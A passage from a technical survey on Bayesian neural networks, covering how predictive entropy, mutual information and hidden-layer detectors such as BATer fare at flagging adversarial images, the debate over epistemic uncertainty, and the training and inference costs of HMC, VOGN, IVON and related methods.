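| 0.99 and 0.01 alternately | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 alternately | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 and 0.51 alternately | 0.562 | 0.374 | 0.188 | 0.058 | 0 |
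| 0.99 every time | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same in the first two rows, although the samples agree completely in one row and sharply disagree in the other. Mutual information and softmax variance separate the two cases. The variation ratio is cruder because it uses only each sample's winning class. It gives 0.5 to samples that barely differ (0.51 and 0.49) and zero to samples that differ much more (0.99 and 0.51).

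Suppose the picture in the last row shows a dog, but an attacker has altered it so that every sampled network gives 99% probability to "cat". Predictive entropy is a low 0.056 and mutual information is zero, so neither score reveals the attack. No other formula applied to the networks' probabilities would reveal it either, because a genuine photograph of a cat could produce the same probabilities.

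### Smith and Gal's argument for mutual information

Smith and Gal argued that mutual information was the right score for detecting adversarial examples, and supported this with an experiment on photographs. Feng and colleagues traced the experiment's positive result to coding errors in 2024, but the paper is still worth reading for its analysis of the scores. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits the paper with popularising the split of predictive entropy into expected entropy and mutual information, which is now standard for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for deciding when a model should decline to answer.

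Predictive entropy also flags harmless images, because an ambiguous digit should get a high-entropy prediction even if nobody has attacked it. Smith and Gal tested this by creating images halfway between two MNIST digits. They first blended the pixels, which gives an overlay of both digits unlike anything in the training data. They also used an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Blending the codes of two digits and reconstructing an image from the result gives something closer to real, if ambiguous, handwriting.

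Entropy rose along both paths wherever the digit was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder's path but peaked clearly along the pixel path. Images halfway between 3,000 random pairs of digits from different classes showed the same pattern. If, as assumed, the autoencoder follows the data manifold reasonably well, then mutual information responds to leaving the manifold, while entropy also responds to ambiguity.

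They also explained why softmax variance, which they considered rather ad hoc, had worked for Feinman's group. Take the Taylor series of log p around p = 1 and keep only the first term, p − 1. Then −p log p becomes p − p². Since the probabilities add up to one, the entropy is approximately 1 − Σ p_c². Putting this into both halves of the mutual information makes the ones cancel:

mutual information ≈ (1/T) × Σ_t Σ_c p_tc² − Σ_c p̂_c² = C × softmax variance

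The middle expression is the score U that Feinman's group used. The approximation is loose. For samples that alternate between 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 0.480, while the mutual information is 0.637. It is worst for probabilities near zero, which can change how a detector ranks two images. For example, samples that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 have the same softmax variance (0.01) as samples that alternate between 0 and 0.2, but the first set has a mutual information of 0.020 and the second 0.075.

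A more awkward result for detection follows directly from the definitions. Expected entropy cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ mutual information ≤ predictive entropy

An attack that moves probability from the correct class to a wrong one eventually makes the prediction confident, which lowers its entropy. Mutual information must then be low too. If a two-class network's averaged prediction gives the wrong class 99% probability, mutual information cannot exceed 0.056, however much the sampled networks differ. An attack that makes the network confident therefore tends to suppress mutual information, even if it wasn't designed to. This probably helps explain the low uncertainty that Feinman's group found under the longer version of BIM. Mutual information is better than entropy at ignoring ambiguous clean images, but it can't flag an adversarial image that the network classifies with near-certainty.

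### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

A score's quality also depends on the weight samples used to compute it. To examine the samples from MC dropout, Smith and Gal used an autoencoder that compresses each MNIST digit to a point on a plane. Every point on the plane can be decoded into an image, so they could map the network's uncertainty across it. Close to the training data, the map looked sensible. Entropy was high and mutual information was low between the clusters of digits, where the images are ambiguous.

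Further out, the map had holes where the network was confident even though the decoded images were nonsense. For example, it classified a meaningless shape as a 2. An attack that searches for confident mistakes can end up in one of these holes. Smith and Gal attributed the holes to variational approximations being too narrow, since a single dropout network covers only one peak of the posterior.

To fix this, they proposed training several dropout networks from different random starting points and treating all the networks' passes as one pool of samples. Even a small ensemble of this kind removed some of the falsely confident regions. They cautioned that the pool approximates the posterior well only if the posterior consists of many separate peaks of about equal probability and training is about equally likely to reach each of them. They left the use of such ensembles against attacks for future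 research, so the evidence for the fix is a visual improvement in a map of MNIST.

### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Because many defences that work on MNIST fail elsewhere, Smith and Gal also tested on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its final layer with dropout followed by a new fully connected layer. They ran each image through the network 20 times. As in Feinman's networks, the convolutional layers were the same on every pass.

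The harmless images were test photographs and copies with added random noise. The adversarial ones came from BIM, from a one-step gradient attack, and from the momentum iterative method, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps and had recently won an attack competition. Smith and Gal published these AUROCs for the dropout network, now known to be unreliable:

| Attack and budget | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
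|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 5 | 90.0% | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| One-step, ε = 5 | 56.3% | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Momentum, ε = 5 | 91.7% | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| BIM, ε = 10 | 91.7% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| One-step, ε = 10 | 54.7% | 0.480 | 0.529 |
| Momentum, ε = 10 | 90.7% | 0.053 | 0.661 |

They concluded that only mutual information was useful, and that the network was more confident about adversarial photographs than natural ones when confidence was measured by entropy. Mutual information's AUROC of 0.73 is still poor for a detector, and it fell to 0.49 or 0.50 when they counted only the one-step attacks that had changed the label. Leaving dropout on at test time also made the network's classifications less accurate, which they attributed to a high dropout rate.

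After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues found that rejecting the most uncertain images did not raise accuracy, so the detector was no better than chance. Mutual information, which isolates epistemic uncertainty, had no advantage over predictive entropy, so they used only total uncertainty in their own experiments.

### Hidden layers instead of class probabilities

Scores based on class probabilities leave out nearly all of the network's intermediate computation. Two images can produce quite different activity in the earlier layers and still get the same final prediction. Deng and colleagues used such differences in their feature variance score, as did Li, Hsieh and colleagues in their detector BATer, described in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021).

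BATer classifies the image first. Suppose that the answer is "automobile". The detector then feeds the image through the network several times, normally four, drawing new weights each time. For each of a few chosen layers, it puts all the output values from all the passes into one histogram. It does the same for a sample of training images of automobiles, and measures the distance between the two histograms:

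d_j = W(h_j(x), h_j^c)

Here h_j(x) is the histogram of layer j for the image x, h_j^c is the histogram of that layer for training images of the predicted class c, and W is the 1-Wasserstein distance. This distance is how far, on average, the values in one histogram must move to turn it into the other. For example, turning the values 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 2 and 4 moves them by 0, 1 and 2, so the distance is the average of these moves, 1. A logistic regression uses the distances from the chosen layers to classify x as adversarial or not.

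Unlike the five scores above, BATer measures how unusual the activity is for the predicted class, much as Feinman's density score did, rather than how much the sampled networks disagree. Its histogram pools every unit and every pass, so it does not record how much a given unit's output changed from one pass to the next. Feng and colleagues do not count BATer as Bayesian inference and describe it as adding Gaussian noise to the weights of an ordinary network. That is a little unfair, since Li and colleagues trained their network by variational inference, as in Bayes by Backprop.

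They gave two reasons for using random weights. When they plotted the histograms of a VGG16 network (a 16-layer image classifier) on CIFAR-10, adversarial images stood out more clearly in the Bayesian version. They also derived an inequality for networks that are approximately linear over small changes. In these networks, the distance between natural and adversarial outputs is at least as large with random weights as with fixed weights. But a larger distance helps only if the natural images do not also spread further apart, and the inequality does not establish this. In the journal version, *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network*, they acknowledge that they have only observed a larger difference in Bayesian networks and cannot prove it.

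The tests covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 143-class subset of ImageNet with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Li and colleagues used attacks that accounted for the random weights but not the detector. The PGD perturbation budgets were 0.3, 0.03 and 0.02, respectively, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Data | AUROC, Carlini-Wagner | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, PGD | Clean accuracy, Bayesian network | Clean accuracy, ordinary network |
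|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.971 | 92.3% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.941 | 0.989 | 0.976 | 61.5% | 65.1% |

These results are far better than any the probability-based scores had achieved. Randomness also seems to matter, since the same procedure with an ordinary network and a single pass scored between 0.41 and 0.73 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for the Bayesian network. Some of that gap may come from using four passes instead of one, because the group's test on MNIST showed that extra passes help up to a point. Non-Bayesian methods were competitive on the largest dataset, where Feinman's density score detected PGD with an AUROC of 0.989, slightly ahead of BATer.

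The detector is less impressive than its AUROCs suggest when false alarms have to be rare. If it may reject only 1% of clean images, it catches 73% of the PGD attacks on the ImageNet subset and 15% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. The set-up also favoured the detector, because Li's group, like Feinman's, trained the logistic regression on examples of the attack it would face. Li's group also chose the layers separately for each attack, using layers 39, 42 and 43 for PGD on CIFAR-10 but layers 4 and 7 for Carlini-Wagner. However, the journal version reports that a detector trained on one attack can recognise others.

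An attacker who knows about BATer does much better. Li's group noticed that PGD images had unusually spread-out hidden outputs, so they added a penalty to the attack that keeps the class scores close together. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the AUROC from 0.971 to 0.893, and the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 81% to 0.2%. The attack did not use the detector's gradients because the group thought the Wasserstein distance was too hard to differentiate. For *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network*, they found a way to differentiate the distance and attacked the classifier and the detector together. The AUROC was then 0.801 on CIFAR-10 and 0.644 on MNIST, although the classifier got somewhat more of the attacked images right (11.2% and 20.3%).

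### The dispute over epistemic uncertainty

Smith and Gal's argument assumes that mutual information measures what the model has not learned. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) doubted both this and the assumption that total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. By 2026 there was a substantial literature on the question. Only some of the criticisms matter for detection, because a detector works as long as adversarial images score higher than clean ones, even if the theory of uncertainty behind the score is unsound.

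Some objections concern the formula for mutual information. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists properties that mutual information lacks. Mutual information changes when the samples shift but stay equally far apart, as when 0.4 and 0.6 become 0 and 0.2. It also isn't highest under complete ignorance. If the sampled probabilities of "cat" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, mutual information is 0.193, but if half are 0 and half are 1, it is 0.693. The paper argues for using the variance of each class's probability instead, which Smith and Gal had called ad hoc. Variance passes the first test, but if complete ignorance means an even spread, as I read it, variance fails the second in the same way, since it is 0.083 for the even spread and 0.25 for the split between 0 and 1.

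*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) compares mutual information with other scores based on the KL divergence. Mutual information is the average divergence of the sampled predictions from their mean, and reverse mutual information swaps the two arguments. For sampled probabilities that alternate between 0.99 and 0.01, mutual information is 0.637 and reverse mutual information is 1.61. Changing the formula might improve the ranking of images on which the samples disagree, but it can't help with the dog that every sampled network classifies as a cat, because all these measures are zero when the sampled predictions are identical.

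A second objection is about the word "epistemic". Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that mutual information is only an estimate of that part, and possibly a very inaccurate one. It names Smith and Gal's paper among those that do not clearly distinguish a model's predictions from the process that generates the data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that mutual information is incompatible with the common definition. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In another region, a single hidden bit determines every label. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the hidden bit, so mutual information in the second region stays at log 2, although one label from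 there would reduce it to zero.

This is a serious problem for someone deciding what data to collect. It is more of an advantage for a detector, because a detector should flag inputs from regions that the training data never covered, however large the training set is.

Young's other main result is more worrying because it concerns the disagreement that one can measure. In a noisy version of the same example, the correct mutual information was 0.368 throughout training, but Young's estimate from the disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. All eight had learned the same averaged prediction, so they disagreed less with more training even though none of them could determine the right answer. The theorem behind this applies to training that converges on a single best predictor, which may not happen in an ordinary ensemble trained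 on one dataset. For that case, Young analysed linear models with more weights than data points and found that disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Neither result covers variational posteriors directly, but both suggest that a detection threshold may have to change whenever the training procedure does.

A wide posterior also does not guarantee a sensitive detector. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that a posterior can remain spread over many weight settings even when they all compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but leaves every output of the network unchanged. Hidden-layer scores might differ between equivalent networks, because the output of a given unit will vary if the samples include such swaps. BATer's pooled histograms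 avoid this problem because they ignore which unit produced which value.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information as a measure but finds that it shrinks as networks grow wider. Kirsch suggests that a wide network already averages over many internal sub-networks, so separately trained copies tend to agree. Kirsch reproduced the effect with explicit ensembles by dividing 24 ResNet-50s into groups, averaging the predictions within each group and measuring the disagreement between groups. As the groups got larger, the disagreement on unfamiliar images collapsed, and detection slowly got worse. The same would happen to Smith and Gal's dropout ensembles if someone averaged each network's passes before comparing the networks, instead of pooling the individual passes.

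But detection can improve even when mutual information shrinks. In Kirsch's experiment with wider networks on MNIST, mutual information fell while detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for networks of 4 million to 41 million parameters. The largest networks were better at detecting images from classes left out of training, even though mutual information made up only about 20% of their predictive entropy. Expected entropy, the supposedly aleatoric part, often detected these images better than mutual information did. Neither experiment included adversarial images, for which the bound on mutual information is a more immediate concern.

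Christensen's group traced part of the shrinkage to the number of samples. Suppose that 19 of 20 sampled networks are certain of one class, and the other gives it a probability of 95%. Expected entropy is 0.0099 and mutual information is 0.0075. In a two-class problem, no other set of 20 predictions with the same predictive entropy has higher mutual information. When a network is this confident, mutual information must therefore be smaller than expected entropy, whatever the posterior looks like. The group proved this limit for two classes, and their simulations support it for more. It applies only where expected entropy is below log(2)/T, which is 0.035 for 20 samples and 0.007 for 100. Estimates of mutual information from few samples are also too low on average. Drawing more samples eases both problems and improved detection in the group's experiments, but each extra sample requires another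 pass through the network or, in an ensemble, another network to train.

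## The cost of training and running a Bayesian network

A Bayesian detector needs more resources than an ordinary classifier to train, store and run on each input. A method that reduces one of these demands often increases another. Deng and colleagues said in 2021 that BNNs could not scale to real use, and named inefficient training and slow inference as separate faults. Researchers have since made much more progress on training than on inference.

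### The arithmetic for a ResNet-50

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 102 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. The table compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with three versions that each make 20 predictions per image, the number Deng's group used.

| Version | Numbers stored | Storage | Networks to train | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 25.6 million | 102 MB | 1 | 1 |
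| MC dropout, 20 samples | 25.6 million | 102 MB | 1 | 20 |
| Mean-field Gaussian, 20 samples | 51.2 million | 205 MB | 1 | 20 |
| Ensemble of 20 | 512 million | 2.05 GB | 20 | 20 |

Storage is the smallest problem. A mean-field Gaussian doubles the stored numbers to 205 megabytes, and the ensemble takes 2 gigabytes, but either fits easily on a modern graphics card. The main difficulty with the ensemble is having to train 20 networks.

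All three versions need 20 forward passes per image. Nobody knows in advance which inputs are adversarial, so the detector has to check every one. A company that runs its classifier on ten machines would therefore need about 200. The passes are independent and can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

Running a Bayesian network takes much less computation if only the last few layers are random, because the system can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last ones. Feinman's dropout network allows this, and Deng and colleagues built their method on the same idea. If the first layer has random weights, the system must rerun the whole network on each pass, because every later layer receives different inputs.

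### Why random weights slow down training

Ordinary training already uses noisy gradients because each step computes them from a small batch of images instead of the whole training set. Variational inference adds more noise because the ELBO contains an average over the weight distribution q, which training estimates from one or a few random draws.

A single weight is enough to show how large the noise can be. Suppose that the loss is ½hw², where h is its curvature, and that q is a Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ. A draw is w = μ + σε, with ε from a standard Gaussian. Leaving out the KL term, which adds no noise here, the gradients are

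for μ: hμ + hσε

for σ: hμε + hσε²

The single-draw gradients for μ and σ have the correct averages, hμ and hσ. But even at the best mean, μ = 0, the gradient for μ has a standard deviation of hσ, and the gradient for σ has a standard deviation of √2 × hσ, about 1.4 times its average. Averaging S draws divides these standard deviations by √S, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 passes per training step. A lower learning rate also smooths out the noise, but it makes training longer. In a real network, one draw shifts millions of weights at once, and the noise in each weight adds noise to the gradients for the others.

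In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) measured how much slower training is with Bayes by Backprop, the mean-field method from Blundell's group. They trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 to 67.7% accuracy in 210 epochs (passes through the training set) using Adam, a standard optimiser that sets a separate step size for each weight. Bayes by Backprop took 800 epochs and reached 64.6%. They could not get it to train AlexNet or ResNet-18.

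### The price of a nearly exact posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does without a family of simple distributions. It treats the weights w as the position of a particle moving over a landscape, where the height U(w) is minus the logarithm of the posterior. The evidence p(D) only raises or lowers the whole landscape and has no effect on the motion. To draw a sample, HMC gives the particle a random momentum p and follows its path in many small "leapfrog" steps. The total energy, H = U(w) + ½‖p‖², would stay constant if the simulation were perfect. HMC accepts the end point with probability

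min(1, exp(−ΔH))

where ΔH is the energy error that has built up on the way. If it rejects the end point, the computation for that path is largely wasted. Each leapfrog step needs the gradient over the entire training set, because random batches would spoil the energy calculation.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a modern architecture, mainly to learn how a BNN behaves when its posterior is close to exact. Their image classifier was a 20-layer ResNet. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, and replaced the usual ReLU with a smooth activation function. They trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, with 80 on each of 512 Google TPUv3 chips.

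The group set the length of each path to π/2 times the standard deviation of the prior, which comes to 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. They ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. This took 3 × 290 × 70,248, or about 61 million, gradients over the full training set. An ordinary training run of 200 epochs computes the equivalent of 200 such gradients, so the same computation could train roughly 300,000 ordinary networks.

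Larger steps would require less computation, but the energy error grows quickly with step size. In a shorter test, the average acceptance probability fell from 72.2% at a step size of 0.00001 to 22.2% at 0.0001. Storing the samples would also become difficult for a bigger network, since 720 samples of a ResNet-50 would contain 18.4 billion numbers.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption. Agreement is the share of ordinary test images on which a method predicts the same class as HMC. HMC's own figure is the agreement between one chain and the other two.

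| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 94.01% | 70.91% |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 71.04% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% | 91.52% | 76.99% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 75.40% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.32% | 91.54% | 78.80% |

All the accuracies are low by the usual standards for CIFAR-10 because the group did not use data augmentation, which means randomly cropping and flipping training images. HMC did best on clean images, but Langevin dynamics, a sampler that adds noise to ordinary training steps, came within half a percentage point after 10,000 epochs, about one six-thousandth of the computation HMC used.

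HMC did worst on corrupted images, slightly below even a single ordinary network. This counts against the idea that a better posterior makes a network more reliable on altered inputs. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising images from a different dataset. Using the network's confidence as the score, its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. For CIFAR-100, whose images look more like those of CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.857 and 0.853. A specialised non-Bayesian method scored 0.991 on SVHN and 0.882 on CIFAR-100.

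Izmailov and colleagues also examined the effect of temperature, τ. Researchers often raise the posterior to the power 1/τ. A "cold" posterior, with τ below 1, concentrates on the most probable weights. Florian Wenzel and colleagues had reported that BNNs need cold posteriors to match even a single ordinary network, which suggested that something was wrong with Bayesian inference in this setting. But Izmailov's group found that, for a network that classifies film reviews, the standard temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of all the values they tried. They traced most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which effectively gives the network more data than is counted in the formula for the posterior. Cold posteriors did make the image classifier more robust to noise in its inputs.

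Even this much computation does not guarantee an exact posterior. By a standard diagnostic, the three chains agreed on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but there were clear signs that they were sampling different regions for some individual weights. The group recommends HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and calls it impractical for most realistic uses.

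Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) would probably have needed even more computation with ReLU, the activation function in a standard ResNet-50. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it has a kink at zero. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024) proved in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* that HMC still samples from the correct distribution despite the kink, but loses much of its efficiency.

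The reason lies in the leapfrog step, which in effect averages the gradients at its two ends. As the weights move, a unit can switch on or off for some training image, and the gradient then jumps. If this happens partway through a step, the average gives the wrong weight to each side of the jump. For one crossing, the energy error is approximately

ΔH ≈ ½(η₂ − η₁) × v · (g₊ − g₋)

Here η₁ and η₂ are the times the particle spends before and after the kink, v is its velocity, and g₋ and g₊ are the gradients on the two sides. The error disappears only if the particle crosses the kink almost exactly halfway through the step, and Dinh and colleagues prove that few starting points lead to such a crossing.

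With a smooth activation function, the error in one step of size η is proportional to η³. Halving the step size divides the error per step by eight, and the error over the whole path by four because the path now has twice as many steps. At a kink, the error is proportional to η, so halving the step size only halves it. In an idealised model with d independent weights, the computation per proposal grows as d^(5/4) for smooth functions and d^(3/2) for functions with kinks. Going from 1,000 weights to 25.6 million would multiply the computation by about 324,000 for smooth functions and 4.1 million for functions with kinks. A real network's weights are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

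The experiments used small networks but support the theory. On synthetic data, sampling was more than four times as efficient with smooth sigmoid units as with ReLU units, measured at the acceptance rate that was best for sigmoid. In predicting people's ages from photographs, the average acceptance rate was 0.55 for sigmoid and 0.22 for ReLU. The prediction errors were nearly the same once each sampler was well tuned, so ReLU's kink mainly wastes computation.

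### Training at close to the ordinary price

The most successful attempts to reduce the computation needed for variational training changed the optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where this average is large. A related quantity can also be used to estimate how uncertain a weight should be. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well and the spread of its distribution should be small. Natural-gradient methods use this connection to learn the spread as a by-product of adapting the step size.

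Osawa and colleagues used a method of this kind called VOGN (variational online Gauss-Newton). For each weight, it computes the spread from

σ² = 1 / (N(s + δ))

where N is the number of training examples, δ comes from the prior, and s is a running average of squared gradients. Unlike Adam, VOGN squares the gradient of each example before averaging. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, Adam averages them to zero and then squares, giving zero. VOGN gets 9, which correctly records that both examples care about the weight. Standard software computes only the average gradient of a batch, so VOGN needs extra work to recover the individual ones.

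"Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles" used variational online Gauss-Newton (VOGN) to train ResNet-18 on ImageNet with 128 graphics processors. VOGN reached 67.4% accuracy in 90 epochs, compared with 66.4% for Adam and 67.8% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each epoch took 76 seconds, compared with 44 for Adam and SGD, so the whole run took about 1.9 hours instead of 1.1. That is a modest increase for a variational posterior at this scale, but on other networks VOGN took up to five times as long as Adam. It also added settings to tune, including the temperature, the number of weight samples and a damping factor that controls the noise.

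This result predates the complaint by Deng's group, so "cannot scale" was already too strong in 2021 if it meant only that training at scale was impossible. It would have been fairer to say that training was slower, harder to implement and harder to tune.

The next version removed most of the remaining cost. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON (improved variational online Newton), which estimates the curvature for each weight as

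ĥ = ĝ × (w − m) / σ²

Here m is the weight's mean, w is the random draw, and ĝ is the ordinary batch gradient at w. The formula compares how far the draw moved the weight with how much the gradient changed. In the one-weight example with loss ½hw², its average is exactly h. IVON therefore needs only a few extra operations per weight and no gradients for individual examples. A single estimate can be negative, which would not give a valid variance, so a correction term keeps the running average positive.

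The doubling of stored numbers also matters less during training than it seems, because Adam already stores two running averages beside each weight. IVON stores the same number of values as Adam: a mean, a running average of the gradient and a running average of the curvature. It computes σ from the curvature average.

Shen and colleagues used IVON to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet and versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with up to 773 million weights. Training took nearly the same time as with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On ImageNet, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for SGD. The largest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, where lower means better predictions of the next word. These are good results on networks of the size that earlier critics had in mind, but the group also reports that IVON does not work well with batch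 normalisation, which many image classifiers use.

Later papers use IVON as an established tool. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) reports the same near-equality in training time on both ResNet-50 and GPT-2. *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies* (2025) applies IVON to astronomy. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses it to study how models learn a task from examples in their input. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts it to differentially private training, which limits what a network can reveal about any one training example.

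Papers differ on how easy IVON is to use. Shen and colleagues say that good results often come very easily, because most settings carry over from standard optimisers. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) calls IVON state of the art but reports extensive tuning on a network of only 83 weights. IVON fit the training data better than the competing method, but it took 500 epochs instead of 17. Results from such a small network are weak evidence about large ones, where IVON has strong results.

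### Other ways to train a large posterior

*Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (Wenger, Coker and colleagues, 2025) removes the KL term from the objective. This term normally stops the spreads from shrinking to zero. Some spread remains without it because a large network has many more weights than the data can determine, and gradient descent changes only the combinations of weights that affect the training loss. Suppose again that two weights matter only through their sum. Training shrinks the spread of the sum and leaves the spread of their difference as it was at the start.

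The group proved a precise version of this for linear models with more weights than data points. Gradient descent finds the distribution closest to its starting distribution, in 2-Wasserstein distance, among all those that fit the training data perfectly. The model has no uncertainty at the training points and the prior's uncertainty in directions the data do not cover. A detector based on the data manifold needs this behaviour, but the proof does not extend to deep networks.

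Their image experiments used networks up to ResNet-34, with random weights only in the first and last layers. Memory use during training rose by as little as 10%, and training time was similar to that of an ordinary network. One weight sample per step was enough if the learning rate was low, although training sometimes needed slightly more epochs. Prediction still needs a complete pass through the network for each weight sample, because the first layer is random.

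Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the ELBO altogether. The method matches the slope of log q(w) to the slope of the log posterior, which researchers call the score. The evidence p(D) does not depend on the weights, so it vanishes from the slope. At each iteration, the method draws weights from the current approximation q_t and chooses the next q to minimise

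α_t × ‖∇log q(w) − ∇log q_t(w)‖² + ‖∇log q(w) − s(w)‖²

where s(w) is the score of the posterior, estimated from a batch of data. The first term keeps q from changing too abruptly. Since the draws come from the old approximation, training does not have to compute how they would change with the new one, a step that standard variational inference cannot avoid.

Kim tested a ResNet-101 with 43 million weights and a vision transformer with 305 million. The times below are for one training step with 16 images on an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor from 2017.

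| Training method | ResNet-101, time | ResNet-101, memory | Transformer, time | Transformer, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.126 s | 0.30 GB | 0.203 s | 2.09 GB |
| Standard variational inference | 0.246 s | 0.96 GB | 0.301 s | 6.85 GB |
| Score-based | 0.326 s | 0.33 GB | 0.432 s | 2.30 GB |

The score-based method takes more than twice as long per step as ordinary training. Its reported memory use is very low, which is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. The method keeps an old and a new approximation, each with a mean and a spread for every weight. For the transformer, those four sets of numbers alone would take up 4.9 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The measurements may leave out part of the storage or have been made at lower precision.

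Kim also started from publicly available pretrained weights, because training such large networks from scratch is very difficult, and adapted them to small datasets of pets, flowers, aircraft and textures. Many people use large networks this way, so the test is reasonable, but it is much less demanding than the ImageNet runs with IVON.

### One probabilistic pass instead of many

Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) attacked the cost of prediction. Their probabilistic forward pass sends a mean and a variance through the network in place of sampled values, much as probabilistic backpropagation does, and works for convolutional networks as well. When a random weight with mean μ_w and variance σ_w² multiplies a random input with mean μ_x and variance σ_x², the product has

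mean = μ_w × μ_x

variance = σ_w² × μ_x² + μ_w² × σ_x² + σ_w² × σ_x²

If a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25 and its input has mean 3 and variance 1, their product has mean 6 and variance 2.25 + 4 + 0.25 = 6.5. A unit adds up the means and variances of all its products, assuming they are independent. After ReLU, the distribution is no longer Gaussian, so the method substitutes a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The system can then draw any number of samples from the distribution of the raw class scores and compute mutual information from them without rerunning the network.

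The group measured the time per image on an ARM Cortex-A72, a processor for small devices. They did not measure the last column, which is 30 times the ordinary network's time.

| Network | Ordinary network | 30 weight samples | Probabilistic pass | 30 × ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.094 ms | 598 ms | 0.152 ms | 2.8 ms |
| LeNet-5 | 0.242 ms | 744 ms | 1.38 ms | 7.3 ms |
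| ResNet-18 | 35 ms | 29,075 ms | 763 ms | 1,050 ms |

The speed-ups over sampling are 3,936, 540 and 38 times, but most of this comes from differences in software. A compiler tuned the ordinary and probabilistic networks for the processor, while the sampled networks ran in Pyro, a general-purpose library. Compared with 30 well-tuned ordinary passes, the probabilistic pass would be about 19 times faster for the smallest network but only 1.4 times faster for ResNet-18. Compared with 20 such passes, it would be slightly slower for ResNet-18. The last column leaves out the time needed to draw the random weights, so the true advantage lies between these estimates and the measured speed-ups, and it clearly shrinks as the network grows.

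Accuracy is a more serious obstacle. On CIFAR-10, the probabilistic ResNet-18 classified 91.2% of images correctly, nearly the same as the sampled network it came from. It was better at recognising unfamiliar SVHN images, with an AUROC of 0.959 instead of 0.892. On CINIC-10, a harder ten-class set that includes shrunken ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 63.9% and the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.783. Klein and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian assumption does not hold for more complex data. The method is not ready for ordinary photographs, since it loses this much accuracy even on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

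Klein's group did not try ImageNet because they considered variational training there "prohibitively expensive", although Shen and colleagues had already done it with close to the normal amount of compute. The difference is partly due to tools, since Klein's group used a standard variational library. They also ran 110 trials to find good settings for CIFAR-10 alone, so the compute for a single training run can understate the total needed to get a working BNN.

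### The cost that remains for a detector

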